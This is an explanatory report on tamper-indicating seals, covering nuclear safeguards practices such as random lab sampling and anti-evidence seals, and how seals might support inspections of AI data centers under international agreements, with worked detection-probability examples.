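Checking seals in place saves time but gives up the laboratory's examination of the inside. As a compromise, inspectors could check most seals where they hang and send a few, chosen at random, to the laboratory. The host state would then have to make every defeat good enough to pass the laboratory's examination, because it couldn't know which seals would go there. The inspectors should choose the seals at the site on day 90, because a list sent in advance would let the state concentrate on defeating the others.

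Random choice also helps before a seal goes on. *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) suggests surprise inspections and two protocols, "choose or keep" and "keep the used parts", for cases where the host state's staff install the seals.

In choose or keep, inspectors decide at random which of several supposedly identical devices to install and which to take away and examine. Suppose the state supplies ten devices, one of them altered, and the inspectors install one and send the other nine to a laboratory. The altered device has a one-in-ten chance of going on the container and a nine-in-ten chance of being examined. The state could alter all ten, but then the laboratory would have nine chances to detect the alteration.

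More host-state staff may handle seals in future. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) describes Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, for which someone will have to seal casks before shipment and remove the seals on arrival, roughly every day for several decades. Sending inspectors for each of these seals would be a heavy burden on the IAEA.

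Inspectors should keep used seal parts because a forger can use them. Johnston notes that new and used parts are often available, which can make counterfeiting fairly easy. If an inspector takes 40 seals on a trip and installs 37, they have to bring back the other three, along with the remains of every seal they cut off. If a seal is lost, the inspectorate should treat that seal's number as compromised. Guarded storage also makes it harder for the state to plant a defect in a seal before day 0. In their study of 94 seals in the 1990s, Johnston and Garcia already thought most of the designs would benefit significantly from changes in procurement, storage, installation, inspection, removal, disposal and training.

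### Replacing seals and designs

White and colleagues call periodically replacing individual seals a best practice. The longer a seal stays in place, the more time an adversary has to plan an attack on it, or to keep exploiting a container it has already opened. If inspectors fit a new seal on day 90, a state that defeated the old one on day 40 has to start again. But the new seal doesn't show what happened on day 40, so inspectors still need to examine the old one.

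Inspectors always replaced the metal cup seal when they authenticated it, because they had to cut it off. A seal that they can check in place can stay on the same container for years, which is much of its appeal but also gives the state more time to work out how to defeat it. Replacing some of these seals on each visit would limit that time and give the laboratory its random sample.

Whole seal designs need replacing for a similar reason. Replacement is slow, and until it is complete the state can target a container that still has the old seal. The inspectorate should therefore start with the containers that matter most, such as those holding weapon-usable material.

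### Vetting inspectors

Most of these measures fail if the inspector works for the host state. Johnston and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the IAEA did little or no background checking on its employees, including inspectors and the staff who process and interpret their data, either before or after hiring them. *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions*, a letter in Physics Today, makes the same complaint and adds that insiders might defeat even well-designed seals. The agency may have tightened its checks since then.

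Johnston and colleagues considered several objections to background checks and found none convincing. Checks are expensive and imperfect, and privacy laws can complicate them. Another objection is that the facility's staff usually escort inspectors, but an escort from the host state doesn't protect against an inspector whom that state has bribed. An international agency faces a harder problem, because it would probably need information from an applicant's own government, which may be one that it inspects.

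They also warn that vetting can be done badly, citing US agencies' use of polygraphs. They think treating employees well is probably the best defense, because disgruntled staff are more likely to steal or spy. An inspectorate could also send one inspector to install a seal and another to examine it, so that a state would have to bribe both.

### Assessing vulnerabilities early and often

Johnston complains that sponsors often waited until a seal was ready for production, or already in it, before asking his team to assess it. By then it was usually too late to change anything. The IAEA requires a positive assessment before it deploys a seal. According to *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems*, a bad result at that stage can mean the agency never uses the seal. Member states have already invested a lot of money in it, so everyone involved has a reason to hope for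 a lenient verdict. Assessing a seal during its design avoids some of these problems, although it costs more and delays deployment.

Assessments also need repeating, because tools improve and people start using seals in ways the designers did not expect. Johnston recommends assessing the whole system, since attacks often occur where two parts meet. He wants senior managers to receive the findings unedited. The assessors should also hand over samples of the seals they attacked, which inspectors could use for training.

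Who assesses a seal also matters. Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, says that manufacturers, vendors and users typically greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. His own team included an artist, a former car-body repairman, an industrial psychologist, physicists, technicians and students. Most of these people have no stake in a particular seal, and some are skilled at repairing damage so that it doesn't show.

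### Seals that erase a secret

Better practice doesn't change the basic weakness of an ordinary seal. The seal has to preserve a record of the opening in a building that the host state controls. An anti-evidence seal instead holds a secret from the start and erases it when opened. An inspector who finds the secret missing or wrong concludes that someone got in. There is no alarm record for the state to hide, so to cover up the opening it would have to restore the erased secret.

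A 2005 paper by Johnston describes five types of anti-evidence seal. Only the complexity seal was in use at the time, and his main example was Cobra. Its pattern of bright and dark fibers is the evidence that nobody has opened it, and opening it should destroy the pattern. By this definition, Sandia's Puck would also qualify. But a complexity seal's pattern is complicated rather than secret, and the team found such patterns easier to copy or transfer than one might assume. The other four types rely on something the intruder can't see.

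### The Time Trap

The Time Trap is a battery-powered prototype with a small display, and its parts cost $8 in 2006. On day 0 of the ninety-day example, the inspector presses a start button, and the seal uses the exact microsecond of the press to generate a secret key, a number from 1 to 65,535. The inspector writes down the key, puts the seal inside the container and closes the lid. From then on the display is blank. Every minute, the seal calculates a new two-letter code from the key and the time, using a hash function, a formula that is very hard to run backward.

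Suppose the host state opens the container at 2:10 a.m. on day 40. A sensor detects the light, and the seal erases the key within microseconds and parts of the formula within a few milliseconds. The display then freezes on the time and that minute's code, say RF. When the inspector opens the container at 10:00 a.m. on day 90, the display still shows 2:10 a.m. on day 40.

If the state replaced the seal with a counterfeit that showed the correct time on day 90, the counterfeit would also need the correct code for 10:00 a.m. Nobody can calculate that code without the key. Each code has two letters, each from a set of 13, so there are 169 possible codes, and the state's single guess has a 0.6% chance of being right. Seeing the code RF doesn't help the state much, because about 400 different keys would have produced it at 2:10 a.m.

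If nobody has opened the container, the inspector's arrival triggers the erasure. The display freezes at 10:00 a.m. with the code for that minute, and the inspector checks the code with a computer program or reports it to headquarters. An ordinary telephone line is enough because the seal has already erased the key and will use a new one next time.

A longer code would be harder to guess, but the key would have to be longer too. Six letters would give 4.8 million possible codes, so a single code would usually match only one of the 65,535 keys. A state that knew the formula could then find the key by trying every one.

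Inspectors also need an accurate clock. If their time is uncertain by half a minute, an intruder might exploit that uncertainty just before they open the container. Johnston suggests guarding the container for slightly longer than the likely clock error before opening it. He also advises against taking the time from civilian GPS signals, which people can fake.

The design has two advantages for treaty inspections. First, an inspector who doesn't know the key can't report the correct code without opening the container, so headquarters can tell whether the inspector checked the seal. This also limits what a bribed inspector can do, as long as someone else installed the seal and kept the key. Second, the seal is inside the container, where a forklift can't hit it, so the state can't blame damage to the seal on a forklift.

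But an inspector has to open the container to read the Time Trap, and nuclear inspectors often use seals so that they don't have to open anything. The team's Talking Truck Cargo Seal lets an inspector read it by radio from outside the truck. The inspector's handheld reader sends a password through the wall, and if nobody has opened the truck, the reader plays the advertising slogan it chose at random when the seal was installed. After an intrusion or a wrong password, it plays a different slogan, so the intruder can't tell that the seal has detected anything. The team used a recorded voice partly to keep inspectors alert, because it thought automated readers distracted them from what they were checking.

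| Prototype | What the inspector checks | Chance of guessing it | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Trap | The time of opening and a two-letter code | 1 in 169 | $8 |
| Blinking Lights Seal | Two digits that flash after the inspector enters a password | 1 in 25 | $5 |
| Talking Truck Cargo Seal | One of 135 slogans | 1 in 135 | $20, plus $45 for the reader |

These odds apply only to guessing. A state that learned the key from an inspector's notebook, or altered the seal before day 0, would not need to guess. Johnston and colleagues rated the security of the Time Trap and the Talking Truck as high, but called the ratings speculation because none of the prototypes was fully developed. Nobody outside the team appears to have published an attempt to defeat any of the prototypes.

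### Town crier monitoring

The same idea can provide a prompt warning. An ordinary burglar alarm sends a signal when someone breaks in, so an intruder who blocks the signal goes unnoticed. *The "Town Crier" Approach to Monitoring* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) proposes sending a signal for as long as nobody has broken in. The method is named after the watchmen who called out the hour and "All's well", so that townspeople knew something was wrong if the call didn't come.

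A town crier signal that never changed would be easy to imitate, so it has to be unpredictable. Before day 0, the inspectors make a long list of random values, called a one-time pad, and put one copy in the monitoring equipment and another at headquarters. Every second, the equipment sends the next value on the list, and a computer at headquarters checks it. If a sensor detects an intruder, the equipment erases the rest of the list and can no longer send the right values. At one byte per second, ninety days takes about 7.8 million values, or 7.8 megabytes. An impostor would have a 1 in 256 chance of guessing one value and about one chance in a trillion trillion of guessing ten in a row.

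The regular status messages of existing electronic seals also reveal an interruption. But those seals calculate their authentication codes from a key, so their messages could in principle help a codebreaker, whereas one value from a random list reveals nothing about the next. Equipment that uses a random list also needs no incoming messages and very little computing, which should make it easier for a host state to examine and accept. *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (Johnston, Timmons and Warner, 2007) adapts the one-time pad to protect monitoring data as well. Its cipher is unbreakable until an intruder gets inside the equipment and, according to the paper, still gives good security afterward.

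Town crier monitoring might also ease a dispute over who supplies the equipment. The host state worries about spying and safety if the inspectors supply it, while the inspectors don't trust the readings if the host state does. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the host state build several copies and that the inspectors provide only the random values. The inspectors would then use choose or keep to pick the copy to install. This depends heavily on how well the inspectors can find hidden alterations in the copies they take home, since an altered copy could pass the whole list of random values to the state.

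The team built a rough prototype from two laptops and inexpensive sensors, some of them intended for high-school science lessons, and put it in an old delivery truck. Over 171 hours, mostly with the truck parked, the receiver missed one of 616,322 signals and the system raised no false alarms. It detected all 16 intrusions in the main tests and another 30 in shorter ones. In every case, though, the intruder was one person who raised the rear door or climbed in from the driver's compartment, so the tests didn't cover subtler methods.

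The absence of false alarms in 171 hours also doesn't show that they are rare. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one every 57 hours, which would mean about 38 false alarms from a single truck over ninety days.

Inspectors also have to decide how long a gap in the signals they can tolerate. At the rate in the test, about 13 signals would go missing in ninety days. These gaps do no harm if each lasts one second and an attack takes several minutes. But a cable fault could last an afternoon, and the inspectors would have to treat it as a possible intrusion, even if the host state had a good explanation. Johnston and colleagues suggest sending each signal over two or more channels, such as a wire and a radio link, so that only one needs to get through.

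### Why hasn't a treaty body adopted them?

No treaty body appears to use a seal that holds a hidden secret and erases it when someone opens the container. The team briefly demonstrated town crier monitoring in the United States, where it was developed, in a nuclear materials storage building at the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas. The IAEA's closest equivalents are Cobra, if one accepts Johnston's broad definition, and electronic seals such as EOSS that erase their keys when someone opens the case. When someone opens the fiber loop, however, EOSS adds an entry to its log, which makes it a conventional seal in Johnston's terms.

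Johnston and Warner list several problems, starting with the complaint that "nobody is interested in better seals". The others include battery life, control of the secret keys, the choice of sensors, intruders who get past the sensors, and unknown reliability and false-alarm rates. Johnston and Warner also say that anti-evidence seals require more work than most users do now, and that their own prototypes may not be the best way to apply the idea.

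Batteries are a particular problem because an electronic seal can't keep its secret key without power. The Time Trap erases its key if the voltage drops too far, since an intruder might be draining the battery on purpose. Johnston and colleagues accept that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a failed battery from tampering. If 1% of the batteries at a site with 1,000 seals failed between visits, inspectors would have to remeasure ten containers even if nobody had touched them.

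If an intruder gets in without triggering a sensor, the secret stays intact and the seal still gives the inspector the correct code on day 90. The Time Trap can take up to 14 extra sensors and checks them in an unpredictable order, which makes it harder to avoid them all. But each extra sensor can also cause false alarms. Microphones and force sensors in the truck worked well while it was parked but were unreliable on the road, mainly because the truck's suspension was worn.

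There was little demand, partly because of a lack of funding. In 2006, Los Alamos National Laboratory said the team could afford to develop only four of its designs beyond a proof of principle and had found very little interest in Washington. It also said the US Department of Energy had not pursued any significant new seal since 1993. Since 2006, Sandia has developed several seals, including Puck.

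The IAEA may also have less to gain than the team's comparisons suggest. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists conventional electronic seals among those an intruder can defeat by counterfeiting the hardware. That seems too pessimistic for a seal that signs its records with a private key, because a counterfeit wouldn't have the key. Such a seal still has to keep its log safe for ninety days, but the log can record several openings, for instance two in March and none in April. An anti-evidence seal that has lost its secret can show at most one opening time, and may not show even that if its battery has failed.

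## What would seals on server racks and data-center halls detect?

No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI data centers, so the case for sealing them rests on proposals and on comparisons with nuclear practice. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls the IAEA's seals the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware. The inspectors it describes would compare chips' identifiers with a declared inventory, check a site's total computing power, look for tampering, and read the chips' activity logs.

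In this version of the ninety-day example, a data center replaces the uranium container. It has 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. On day 0 the inspectors count the accelerators, trace the cables between them and test the treaty's own sensors, such as power meters, before leaving. Wasil and colleagues also discuss keeping inspectors at some sites permanently, but a host state may refuse. Seals would then be one way to preserve continuity of knowledge until day 90.

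### Which physical changes matter?

If the host state removes accelerators, it can use them at a site the inspectors don't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay in their data centers. A few missing chips would hardly matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on projects that use thousands of accelerators for several months. Removing 1% of the accelerators in the example would yield 1,000, a little short of that, although several sites could each contribute some.

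The host state could replace the missing chips with older ones or empty casings, so that a quick count on day 90 still came to 100,000. Rereading every identifier would expose the swap, but seals are supposed to save inspectors that work. The state could also add accelerators, which would matter if the agreement limited a site's computing power. A seal on an empty rack or an unused hall might reveal the addition.

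Changing the cables can matter as much as changing the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that training the most advanced models requires high-bandwidth links between accelerators. During training, the accelerators repeatedly exchange gradients, which are long lists of numbers used to adjust the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest exploiting this by restricting the connections between groups of accelerators. In their example, 128 accelerators have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text a finished model produces but is too slow for gradients.

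If the slow link carries 1 gigabit per second and the model has a trillion parameters, each of which needs two bytes per exchange, one exchange would take nearly four and a half hours, and 10,000 would take about five years. A modern network card can handle 800 gigabits per second, according to Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. If someone connected the group through one of those cards, the 10,000 exchanges would take a little over two days. Developers can compress gradients or exchange them less often, so the real difference might be much smaller, but one extra cable could still undo the restriction.

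Bandwidth limits may also become less useful. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones and would need seals at many more sites.

The last kind of change is to the sensors. A host state that can alter a power meter to measure only part of the load doesn't need to touch the accelerators.

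As with uranium, an opened seal would only tell inspectors where to look again.

### How many seals would a data center need?

Inspectors could attach seals to individual devices, racks, fenced areas within a hall (cages), or the hall's doors. Sealing smaller areas gives more precise information but requires more seals. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators in 18 trays, which are flat servers that slide in like drawers. If the example site used only these racks, it would have about 1,389 of them. The cages and halls in the table are invented for illustration.

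| What the inspectors seal | Number of seals | Accelerators to recheck after one opening |
|---|---|---|
| Each tray | 25,000 | 4 |
| Each rack, front and back | 2,778 | 72 |
| Each cage of 50 racks | 28 | 3,600 |
| Each of 4 halls, with 6 doors per hall | 24 | 25,000 |

Checking 25,000 tray seals every ninety days would mean about 100,000 checks a year at a single site. The IAEA verified just over 24,000 seals worldwide in 2025. An inspectorate could check a random sample, but it would still have to install all 25,000 and replace those that technicians broke during repairs.

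### Trays, ports and sensors

A seal on a tray would show that someone had opened or pulled out one server. Manufacturers already build similar protection into other equipment. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* describes a security appliance with a seal and tamper switches on its removable lid, and baffles behind its vents to keep people from inserting objects.

AI servers are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for one Nvidia B200 chip according to Petrie and Aarne. Cooling them requires air or liquid to pass through the enclosure, and each opening is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the inside. Liquid coolant could circulate in a closed loop within the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no pipe would lead directly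 from outside to the chips.

Inspectors could also seal network ports. A seal over an unused port would reveal that someone had plugged in a cable, and a seal around a connector would reveal that someone had unplugged it. This would support the bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart propose and disturb the operator less than sealing the whole tray. But seals on only the obvious network ports would not detect the use of a server's other ports, including slots for storage drives, or a cable being cut or joined partway along its length.

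The treaty's own sensors are probably the best devices to seal. The operator's technicians have no routine reason to open them, so inspectors can treat any opening as suspicious. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident enclosures for these devices, with routine inspection of a random sample. They think an agreement that tolerated fairly large errors might need only one sensor per rack, or 1,389 sensors in the example.

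A sample can be much smaller than that. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calculates that if inspectors check 300 randomly chosen items and find no flaws, they can be 95% confident that under 1% of the total are flawed. This assumes that they never miss a flaw in an item they check. Even then, the host state could have altered up to 13 of the 1,389 sensors, which would cover about 940 accelerators.

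### Racks

A rack is a natural unit to seal because it has doors, standard dimensions and a manageable number of accelerators. A broken loop seal on the door handles would show that someone could have reached the trays and the cables behind them. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, because engineers don't have to fit them so closely around a particular chip. But one successful intrusion into a larger enclosure gives access to more accelerators, and technicians need to open it more often.

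Sealing a rack's doors is not enough, because most racks are built to let air through and give technicians access. The side and top panels may come off, and cables and cooling pipes enter through gaps in the top, bottom or back. Inspectors would have to fix the panels in place, cover the gaps with plates that leave room only for the pipes and cables, and on day 90 examine the rack, which the IAEA would call the containment, as well as the seals. The rack's accelerators alone can give off 86 kilowatts of heat, about as much as 43 household heaters, so a cover that blocked the airflow or obstructed the pipes could shut the rack down.

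Someone could also move a whole rack to another building on day 5 and bring it back on day 85 without opening its doors. A seal between the rack and the floor would reveal the move, as it can for a spent fuel cask.

Seals on accelerator racks would also miss some re-cabling. Many of the cables between racks run overhead or under the floor to switches, the devices that direct network traffic, and these are often in separate racks. The host state could change the connections there to join two groups of accelerators into one large cluster without opening a sealed door. Inspectors who care about cluster size should therefore seal the switch racks too, and possibly start with them, because there are fewer of them.

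### Cages and halls

Some data centers divide their halls with wire cages. A seal on a cage door would interfere little with cooling, because air passes through the mesh and the pipes can stay where they are. But it would show only that someone had entered, not which of the 50 racks inside they had touched. Someone could also get in without opening the door, by going over the top, through the mesh, or below a raised floor.

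Cage seals are more useful when combined with rack seals. If a technician enters the cage on day 40 to replace a tray in one rack, intact seals on the other 49 racks would let inspectors recheck only 72 accelerators instead of 3,600. If nobody has entered the cage, they could check the one cage seal and perhaps a few of the racks.

The main door of a working hall is a poor place for a seal, because staff would break it every day. A portal, an exit where guards or instruments check everything that passes, would be better. START I, a US-Soviet nuclear arms treaty, offers some precedent. Wasil and colleagues note that it provided for continuous monitoring of specific facilities. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters and leaves a data center and which devices they handle inside.

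Seals are better suited to doors that nobody should need, such as emergency exits and roof hatches. They could also close off a hall that the agreement required to be empty. A laser curtain could monitor an empty hall too, but it would be of little use in a busy one.

The walls, floor and ceiling need checking as well. Accelerators are small enough to pass through a maintenance panel or a large cable duct, and a new cable needs only a narrow hole. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of design information verification, in which inspectors visit a facility during construction and compare it with its plans to check for hidden rooms. This is much harder in a data center already full of equipment.

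### The site perimeter and the supply chain

Sealing the gate of a busy site would be pointless, because deliveries and staff pass through it all day. Cankaya says inspectors should continuously monitor the outside perimeter, among other things. Cameras and guards there might notice a truck leaving with a thousand accelerators, but they would not detect re-cabling inside.

Seals become useful again once the accelerators are in a crate. Baker and colleagues propose verifying the location and owner of random samples of AI chips, from manufacture until destruction. Inspectors could seal a crate at the factory, check it on arrival, and later seal retired chips awaiting destruction. The crate needs no cooling, and, much as with nuclear containers, nobody would have a legitimate reason to open it on the way.

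Inspectors can learn from seals only about the sites they visit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit for monitoring devices, which cannot detect a forbidden training run in a secret data center or in an ordinary one that lacks the devices. Scher and Thiergart therefore think keeping track of chips is more reliable than looking for hidden buildings.

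### What runs on a closed rack?

Uranium has to come out of a sealed container before anyone can enrich it or make it into a weapon, so an intact seal is evidence that nobody has used it. But an accelerator can be used without opening its rack, because commands, data and results all travel through network cables. From the first day, the host state could stop a permitted job and start a forbidden training run without sending anyone into the hall.

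If each of the 100,000 accelerators performed 10^15 useful operations per second (a round number for illustration), together they would perform about 8 × 10^26 operations in ninety days. Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 operations. The host state could therefore do nearly 80 times the computing of one of those training runs before the day-90 inspection without breaking a seal.

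Wasil and colleagues write that the IAEA's seals let inspectors detect undeclared movement or use of nuclear material. On accelerators in a running data center, seals could detect only undeclared movement. They could detect undeclared use as well if the accelerators were unplugged in a crate, or if an agreement required part of a data center to stay switched off. In the second case, inspectors could seal the power switches in the off position, but they would also have to make sure that no other power supply reached the racks.

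Seals can restrict software indirectly by preserving an arrangement of hardware. If the ports on a group of 128 accelerators stay sealed and the only outside link is slow, the group can't contribute efficiently to a larger training run, whatever code the host state loads. The group could still train a smaller model on its own or run a model for a forbidden purpose.

Inspectors need other instruments to find out what the accelerators are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes using network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. A gateway installed on all the cables between a data center and the outside world would compute hashes, short fingerprints of the traffic, and send only these to the inspectors. The host state would keep the traffic. Later the inspectors would pick some of the hashes, and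 the host state would have to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation to check whether the result is the same.

This system works only if data has no other way out. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring ensures this, and leave open how to provide it. Taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective, according to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Seals could help by showing that nobody has opened the gateway, plugged a cable into a spare port, or opened a closed cable duct. The gateway makes it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out unnoticed, but it doesn't directly prevent the computation.

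The host state could send data out by hidden radio or over the power lines without disturbing any seal. Cankaya, of MIRI, thinks holding such channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At 1 kilobit per second, about 1 gigabyte could get out in ninety days. That is 1/2,000 of the size of a model with a trillion two-byte parameters, but enough for more than 150 million words of text.

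Power meters are a cruder check. Baker and colleagues would compare the electricity the accelerators use with what the declared work should need. A large hidden job would use extra power or make the declared work suspiciously slow. The comparison can't identify a forbidden job that uses the same power as a permitted one, so they would also rerun samples of the declared work on trusted computers.

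Accelerators could also provide cryptographic proof of what code they are running. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking such proof to tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls, so that outsiders could check a data center's digital and physical state together. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current or next-generation accelerators are robust enough for this, because individual researchers on low budgets have repeatedly broken such features in leading companies' products. A host state could also attack the accelerators physically. Seals on the trays would make that riskier but would not protect against an attack over the network.

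### How far do the proposals rely on seals?

None of these proposals depends on seals alone. Petrie and Aarne are the most optimistic about seals. They think inspectors could adapt nuclear-style seals and round-the-clock cameras fairly simply, and note that data centers usually have cameras already. They accept that some older seals are breakable, but argue that it would probably be hard to tamper with a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing.

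This argument works well for removals. To take 1,000 accelerators, the host state would have to open at least 14 full racks and close them again convincingly, and each opening would give inspectors another chance to notice. The argument is weaker where one opening is enough. If all traffic passes through a single gateway, for example, the host state needs to defeat only that gateway's seal. Inspectors should therefore use their best seals and cameras there, and could accept cheaper ones on the racks.

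Cankaya is more skeptical, and lists seals among the things inspectors would examine occasionally, "if present". He thinks full assurance against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future, if ever. The host state can also build a replica of the monitoring equipment and practice on it in secret. His design therefore relies on people and sensors to watch the building continuously, with seals as one helpful layer. An attacker would have to get past all the layers at every attempt, and one failure could expose the whole operation.

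Baker and colleagues give cameras a similar place in their plan, listing them among 15 supplementary measures that they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to get around. Their six main layers are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three could reveal tampering that left no trace on a seal, because some of the people who opened the racks and moved the accelerators might disclose it.

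Harack and colleagues classify rules on data-center computing as impossible to verify today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they outline needs specialized verification hardware inside data centers and a separate data center that both sides have checked. They also discuss enclosures for AI hardware and how large to make them. Seals could protect such equipment between inspections, but the equipment must be built first.

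The proposals also differ on whether evidence of tampering is enough. Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for checking what accelerators have already done. But if an agreement relies on the hardware to block forbidden work in the future, they would want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently when someone breaks in, because a state that had decided to leave the agreement openly wouldn't care about a broken seal. A host state might reasonably worry about installing 100,000 devices that can destroy its chips, particularly if some could go off by mistake.

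### Enclosures in development

Engineers have enclosed small security devices for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably get into the best current enclosures, and they can't estimate the cost per device.

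Few people appear to be building such enclosures for AI accelerators. TamperSec is one company working on them, and Cankaya and colleagues cited it in April 2026 as an example of the approach. In a recruiting post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that TamperSec's product prevents nanometer-scale alterations to AI chips. The company does not appear to have published a test that supports this strong claim.

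*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes an academic system that uses radio waves to protect an entire computer. A transmitter sends a signal through the inside of the case, and a receiver measures what arrives. The case and its contents alter the signal in a characteristic way. If someone opens the case or inserts a tool, the received signal changes and the system raises an alarm. This would suit a server with many vents, because it monitors the space inside instead of every part of the wall. Petrie and Aarne caution that the detection tests had so far used only metal probes.

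The original design also assumed that an attacker couldn't predict how tampering would affect the signal. But *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) argues that a determined attacker might copy or simulate the inside of the case and practice on that. A host state with thousands of identical servers could easily do this. The signal also has to reach every part of the case, or an intruder could work undetected where it doesn't. The later design adds a panel that changes how the radio waves reflect.

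Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as an unsolved research problem. Cankaya (2026) says the same of tamper-evident enclosures that manufacturers could mass-produce quickly and fit to existing equipment. He argues that high-security rooms for government secrets are unsuitable for mass deployment. He wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

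No developer appears to have published a test in which a skilled team tried to open a sealed AI server or rack and close it again without inspectors noticing. Such a test would cost little compared with the hardware. Inspectors could start with ordinary loop seals on a few racks in a working data center. The attackers should have ninety days, spare racks to practice on and permission to use the building's technicians, since a host state would have all of these.

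## How many openings would inspectors miss, and how many false alarms would they face?

No inspectorate has sealed an AI data center, so nobody has measured how many openings inspectors would miss. A worked example can still show which numbers matter most. It uses the same data center as before, with the rack count rounded up, and every input is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
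| Racks | 1,400, each with 72 accelerators (100,800 in total) |
| Seals | One loop seal per rack, holding both doors shut |
| Inspections | Every 90 days |
| Racks the host state opens secretly | 14, enough to remove about 1,000 accelerators |
| Recognition probability, d | 0.2 (pessimistic) or 0.9 (optimistic) |
| False alarms | 0.1% or 1% of seals per quarter |
| Openings for repairs | Four per rack per year |

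As before, d is the chance that an inspector who examines a defeated seal notices the defeat.

### Fourteen defeated seals

An inspector who examines one defeated seal misses the defeat with probability 1 − d. Suppose the host state has defeated k seals and the inspectors examine them all. If their chances with each seal are independent, they miss every defeat with probability (1 − d)^k. The chance that they notice at least one is therefore:

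1 − (1 − d)^k

With d = 0.2 and k = 14, this is 1 − 0.8^14, or 96%. Even inspectors who miss most openings are likely to catch a state that has to open many racks. If the state needs to open only one, such as a rack containing the network gateway, their chance of catching it is 20%.

At ten minutes per seal, examining all 1,400 takes 233 hours, or a week's work for six people. Suppose the inspectors save time by examining each seal with a probability of 10%. Their chance of catching any particular defeat falls to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and their chance of catching at least one of the fourteen falls to 1 − 0.98^14, or 25%. Even if they never missed a defeat on a seal they examined, their chance of catching at least one would be only 77%.

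The least believable assumption here is that inspectors' chances of detecting each defeat are independent. The host state would perfect one method and use it on all fourteen identical seals. If the inspectors don't know what to look for, or their seal reader can't detect it, they will miss all fourteen defeats for the same reason.

In that case, d = 0.2 means there is a 20% chance that the inspectors can recognize the method at all. If they can, they will recognize it on every defeated seal they examine; otherwise, examining more seals won't help.

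| | All seals examined | One seal in ten examined |
|---|---|---|
| Chances independent | 96% | 25% |
| One hidden weakness conceals every defeat alike | 20% | 15% |

If the state exploits a hidden weakness in the seals, examining a tenth of the seals is nearly as good as examining them all, because one defeated seal is enough if the inspectors can recognize the method. They could use the time they save for a different kind of examination. Suppose they send a random tenth of the seals to a laboratory that has a 70% chance of recognizing the method. The sample has a 77% chance of including a defeated seal, so the laboratory has a 54% chance of exposing the state, which is much better than the inspectors' chance if they look at all 1,400 seals on site.

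The real chance of detection is probably between the figures for independence and a perfectly hidden method, because technicians make mistakes. If they visibly botch one seal in fifty, there is a 25% chance that they botch at least one of the fourteen. Combined with the 20% chance that inspectors recognize the method itself, the chance of detection is 40%. But the state can check its own work before day 90 and report a botched seal as an accident.

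### How reassuring is an intact seal?

Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that the host state has opened a particular rack, and they then find that its seal looks intact. Out of 1,000 racks with the same 5% starting chance, the state would have opened 50 and left 950 alone.

If d = 0.9, the inspectors notice 45 of the 50 defeats and miss 5. They see 955 seals that look intact, including those 5, so the chance that the state opened any given rack whose seal looks intact is 5/955, or about 0.5%. If d = 0.2, they miss 40 defeats and see 990 seals that look intact, so the chance is 40/990, or about 4%, only slightly below the 5% they assumed before inspecting.

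For an initial suspicion p, the general formula is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

This leaves out false alarms, which would barely change the result. The initial suspicion matters much more. A rival government might begin with a suspicion of 50%. An intact seal would lower that to 9% if d = 0.9, but only to 44% if d = 0.2.

Finding more seals intact should reassure inspectors only if each seal gives them a separate chance to notice tampering. Suppose they have a 5% suspicion that the state has opened fourteen racks, and all 1,400 seals on the site appear intact. With d = 0.2, their suspicion should fall to 0.2% if the chances of noticing each opening are independent, but only to 4% if one weakness hides every opening. Repeating the same checks every quarter wouldn't lower it further.

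### What do inspectors do about false alarms?

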